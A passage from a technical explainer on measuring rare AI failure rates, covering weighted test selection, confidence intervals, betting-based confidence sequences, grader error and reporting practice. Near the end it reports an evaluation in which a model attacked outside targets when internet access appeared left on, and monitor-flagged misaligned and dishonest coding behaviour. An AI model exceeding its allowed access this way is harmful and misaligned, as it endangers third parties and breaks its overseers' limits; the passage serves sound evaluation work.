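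If every prompt fails only occasionally, a tester can combine the approaches by estimating each prompt's failure probability and fitting a Gaussian process to its logarithm. Even a prompt that nearly always passes then has an informative score. But at 500 to 1,000 responses per prompt, the running example's budget would cover only one or two prompts, so the combination makes sense only when running the model takes little compute and an automated judge can grade the responses.

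## What should a reported failure rate state?

Suppose the half-and-half campaign in the running example finds 20 failures among the flagged prompts and none among the rest, which is close to the usual result. The raw failure share is 2% and the corrected rate is 0.08%. The upper end of the corrected rate's 95% interval is 0.11% by one method and 0.68% by another. All four figures are calculated correctly from the same 1,000 tests, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows how the tester chose the inputs, calculated the interval and decided when to stop testing.

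### Why a binomial interval is wrong for chosen tests

The usual confidence interval for a failure rate is binomial. It is valid if the tests are independent, each has the same chance of failing, and the tester fixed their number in advance. When an adaptive rule selects the tests, the chance of failure changes from test to test and depends on earlier results. The interval is then built around the raw share of tests that failed, which is usually a biased estimate of the failure rate.

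The binomial formula can give the wrong standard error even with the corrected rate, because it doesn't include the weights. For a rate of 0.1% and 1,000 tests, it gives a standard error of 0.1%, whatever share of the draws the tester reserves for random testing. The true standard error is 0.066% if that share is half and 0.14% if it is 10%.

Random tests have a similar problem if the tester keeps checking the results. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% and a company wants to publish "below 0.3%". There is a 5% chance that 1,000 random tests produce no failures, which would put the binomial upper limit below 0.3% and let the company make the claim. If a failure has turned up, the company can continue to about 1,580 tests, where it can make the claim with one failure, then to 2,100 with two and 2,585 with three. Each check alone has a 5% chance of permitting the false claim, but the chance that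 at least one of the four does is about 11%. If the company can keep testing indefinitely, the chance that some check permits the claim approaches 100%.

### A normal interval from weighted results

The simplest valid alternative for a large number of weighted tests is

r̂ ± 1.96 × SD / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation of the n weighted results, w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ). Zrnic and Candès justify such intervals for adaptively chosen tests with the martingale central limit theorem. A martingale is a running total whose next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. The accumulated errors of the weighted results have this property, because weighting makes each result correct on average given the earlier ones.

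Besides the earlier condition that no single result dominates the variance, the theorem requires the tester to set each test's selection probabilities before seeing its result. It also requires the average variance per test to approach a fixed value, which happens if the surrogate and the selection rule eventually stop changing much. Even then, the 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of many tests.

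If 1,000 random tests contain no failures, every result is zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens in 37% of campaigns in the running example. The table shows how often the normal interval contains the true rate of 0.1%.

| Number of tests | Random testing | Half the draws from flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 66% |

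With random testing, running more tests brings the share of intervals that contain the true failure rate close to the nominal 95%. More tests lower that share for the weighted campaign, because the intervals narrow while many campaigns still draw none of the unflagged failures. The weighted intervals would become reliable with enough tests for every campaign to draw many unflagged failures.

### The effective number of failures

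Kim and colleagues could check how often their intervals contained the true rate because they already knew that rate. A tester with a new system needs a warning sign in the data. The usual one is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the number of tests if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. In the running example it is about 510 for 1,000 tests, which looks reassuring. But nearly all of those tests are passes, which add nothing to the estimate.

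Applying the same formula to the failures alone gives a better guide to precision, the effective number of failures. The standard error as a fraction of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of this number. Suppose the tester finds 20 flagged failures, each with a weight of 0.039, and one unflagged failure with a weight of 2. The effective number is 1.9, so the 21 failures give about as much precision as two equally weighted ones, and the standard error is about 70% of the estimate.

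The warning appears only if the tester has drawn a heavily weighted failure. With 20 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, the effective number of failures is 20, so there is no warning. A tester should therefore report both the largest weight any failure could have had (2 here) and the largest weight among the failures found (0.039). If the first is far larger than the second, a single different draw could have changed the estimate substantially.

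### Intervals that hold whenever testing stops

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can look at the results after every test, stop for any reason and report the latest interval. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives confidence sequences for results that lie between known limits. The guarantee holds for any number of tests and doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation.

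Their method works like a set of gambling games, one for each candidate failure rate m. In each game, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the next result at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. After a result z, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − m),

where λ is a stake chosen before the result and limited so that the money can't become negative. If m is the true rate, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The tester therefore rules out every m for which a gambler has reached 20 dollars.

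To get an upper limit on the failure rate, the gambler bets on passes. With the largest allowed stake, each pass in a random test multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m), so after n passes in a row the tester can rule out every rate above about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and here it holds whenever the tester chooses to stop. But a single failure takes all the gambler's money, and the tester can then never set a limit. A gambler who stakes half as much keeps some money after a failure but gains more slowly.

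| Failures in 1,000 random tests | Binomial upper limit, number of tests fixed | Betting, full stake | Betting, half stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.47% | None | 0.74% |
| 2 | 0.63% | None | 0.88% |

In practice, the program adjusts the stake as results come in, which tightens the limit. But a tester who can commit to a fixed number of random tests gets an even tighter limit from the binomial formula.

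*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to weighted tests from a pool, with selection probabilities that can change after every test. The problem closely resembles that of a tester with a surrogate. An auditor wants to know what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated, an AI system scores each transaction, and a person has to check the transactions one by one. The paper replaces z with the weighted result and subtracts the misstatements already found from m, so that each bet concerns only the unchecked transactions.

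The largest possible weight, M, limits the stakes, so even a campaign with no failures can't bring the betting method's upper limit below about 3M/n. Weights average 1, so M is never less than 1, and choosing tests with a surrogate can't bring the upper limit below what the rule of three gives for the same number of random tests that all pass. In the half-and-half campaign, M is 2. With 20 flagged failures, no unflagged ones and the largest allowed stake, the upper limit is 0.68%, the sum of the 0.08% that the tester measured and the 0.60% that the tester can't rule out with 1,000 draws and a maximum weight of 2. The normal interval's upper end is only 0.11% because it leaves out that 0.60%.

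Shekhar and colleagues also use limits that are certain to hold. The failure rate over a pool is at least the share that has already failed, and at most that share plus the untested share. These limits are useful when a few large transactions make up most of the money. In the running example, they show only that the rate is between 0.02% and 99.02%.

A study of financial auditing found that AI scores should set the selection probabilities directly only if the auditor knows how inaccurate the scores can be. Otherwise the auditor has to allow for the worst case, which makes the intervals very wide. A safer option is to draw transactions in proportion to their value and use the scores only to reduce the variance. In simulations with 200 transactions, this method needed far fewer checks when the scores were accurate and stopped using them when they weren't. But misstatements were common in these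 simulations, so the savings don't carry over to rare failures.

*RiLACS* (2021) presents a related method for auditing elections with a confidence sequence. It proves that an auditor can certify a result as soon as the whole interval supports it, without exceeding the chosen risk of error. A company could likewise stop testing as soon as the upper limit fell below the failure rate it wanted to claim.

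### Search first, then estimate from fresh draws

Most of these complications disappear if the tester separates the search for failures from the measurement of their rate, as BAMS did with driving logs:

1. Search for failures by any method, including hunches and the maximum-variance rule.
2. Use the results to train a surrogate, then freeze the surrogate, the selection probabilities and the definition of a failure.
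3. Draw a fixed number of new tests with those probabilities.
4. Calculate the rate and its interval from the new tests.

The new tests are drawn independently with the same selection probabilities, so they are much simpler to analyze than an adaptive campaign. The search cannot bias the estimate, even if nobody recorded how the testers chose their prompts, though a poor search makes the estimate less precise.

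DNV describes a design of this kind for vehicles and drones. The first stage uses a Gaussian process to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The second stage mixes draws from the likely failure region with draws from normal operation, and the weighted results give an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, the limits were tighter than those from random testing. They can be tighter when there are enough draws that the limit is determined by the spread of the results rather than by the largest possible weight.

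Searching leaves fewer tests for the estimate. Suppose the tester in the running example uses 300 tests on the search, which produces the flagged list, and 700 on the estimate. With the best split of those 700 between flagged and unflagged prompts, the standard error is 0.068%. If the tester could have split all 1,000 tests this way, it would have been 0.057%, but the tester didn't have the list at the start. With 1,000 random tests, the standard error is 0.1%.

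If each prompt always gives the same result, the tester can still use the search results by counting the failures found there exactly, as LURE does with earlier tests, and taking the fresh draws from the remaining prompts. If developers fix the failures before the second phase, the old counts no longer apply, and the fresh draws measure the repaired system.

If a tester uses the second-phase results to improve the surrogate, those tests become part of the search. The tester then needs another set of fresh draws to recalculate the estimate, though the main temptation is to reuse the same tests.

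### Limits for regions that look safe

A tester can also put an upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged prompts, which the surrogate predicts will pass, using only tests drawn at random from them. In the half-and-half campaign, about 490 of the random draws are unflagged prompts. If all of them pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.61% for their failure rate. Unflagged prompts make up 98% of use, so they could contribute up to 0.60 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Their true contribution is 0.02 percentage points.

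Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 random tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.02% would take about 15,000. A better surrogate doesn't reduce these numbers, because the limit doesn't depend on the surrogate being right.

The tester has to decide which prompts count as safe before running the tests. Suppose a random test in the supposedly safe region fails, and the tester refits the surrogate with that result. The surrogate might then flag the area around the failure, leaving a smaller safe region in which every test has passed. The rule of three would give too low a limit for that region, because the tester used the test results to define it.

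The same arithmetic sets the detection limit of large random samples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 public conversations and calculated that a misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a detection limit of about one in 200,000 messages for its experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

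### Errors by the grader

The effect of a grader's mistakes on the measured rate is simple to calculate. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and b the share of good outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is then

s·r + b·(1 − r).

If the true failure rate r is 0.1%, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of non-failures (b), the measured rate is 0.1% + 0.999%, or about 1.1%. About ten of every eleven reported failures are false. Importance weighting can't remove this error.

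In principle, the tester can solve the formula for r:

r = (measured rate − b) / (s − b).

This requires a very precise value of b. If people check 1,000 good outputs and find that the grader got 10 of them wrong, the estimate of b is 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That error is three times the rate the tester wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.01 points would require checking about 990,000 good outputs.

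Having people review every output that the grader marks as a failure is much easier. In 1,000 random tests, they would read about 11 outputs, one of which is a real failure. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader misses. To estimate s, the tester can run the grader on failures that people confirmed during the search. The estimate may be too optimistic, especially if the same grader helped find those failures, because failures that are hard to recognise are less likely to be among them.

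Williams and colleagues fix each grader's instructions before measuring anything, and say that their rates describe what the graders report, which may be imperfect. The estimates can also depend on what the grader can see. Sheahan and Carroll compared estimated rates of misaligned behaviour with rates in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average when the grader could read the model's reasoning, and 4.0 when it couldn't. For one category, in which models conceal their uncertainty, hiding the reasoning from the grader roughly tripled the error.

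### What to publish

The table shows what a reader needs to check a failure rate, with entries for the campaign at the start of this section.

| Item | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|
| System | The model with the safeguards that users get |
| Operating distribution | A random sample of 100,000 logged prompts, with dates and exclusions |
| Selection rule and probabilities | Half the draws from the whole pool, half from 2,000 prompts flagged beforehand |
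| Raw counts | 20 failures in 510 flagged draws, none in 490 unflagged draws |
| Corrected rate | 0.08% |
| Interval and method | 95% upper limit of 0.68%, by betting |
| Largest weight | 0.039 among failures found, 2 possible |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 tests, fixed in advance |
| Grader error | People confirmed all 20 failures and found no missed failures among the 490 unflagged passes |

The dates and exclusions behind a failure rate can change what it means. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. They also found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may partly explain this.

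The raw counts and selection probabilities are the most important entries, because readers can use them to recalculate the rest, or to apply another method if they distrust the betting method. The corrected rate alone doesn't show whether the estimate rests on 20 failures or on one failure with a very large weight.

### What developers publish now

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI clearly warns that error rates on its difficult safety conversations and simulated mental-health conversations don't represent ordinary use. It gives similar warnings for its tests with teenage users, for conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and for coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. OpenAI ran the difficult safety conversations without the safeguards used in the product, which is another reason not to read those results as the product's failure rates.

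The card comes close to giving a proper failure rate for one kind of use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and an automated monitor marked 34 of the responses as seriously misaligned, or 0.063%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73, or 0.135%. OpenAI publishes the counts, so a reader who treats the tasks as a random sample can calculate a 95% interval of 0.043% to 0.088% for the new model. The monitor didn't put any response in its most severe category, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on how often it would.

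These figures count the monitor's verdicts, so they depend on its accuracy. If it wrongly flagged three in 10,000 harmless responses, about 16 of the 34 would be false alarms. OpenAI says that, apart from deliberate checks of the monitor, every alarm in the most severe category so far has been false. It also warns that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk among outside users, who give the model different tasks.

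The card also reports raw counts from outside evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute put the model in simulated security challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The wording made a large difference, but these counts don't measure how often such attacks would happen in use, which also depends on how often the model encounters such a situation.

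Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful single-turn requests. This rate covers only harmful requests. If a model gave a harmful answer to 1% of them, and one request in 1,000 was harmful, the failure rate over all use would be one in 100,000. To make that conversion, a reader needs to know how common harmful requests are in actual use and whether the test requests resemble them.

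Clear labels stop readers from mistaking a hard-prompt score for a failure rate, but readers can't calculate the failure rate from that score if cases that earlier models handled well had no chance of being selected. OpenAI still wrote in June 2026 that it was using its hard-prompt results for launch decisions as well as system cards. For failures too rare to appear in a representative sample, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias.
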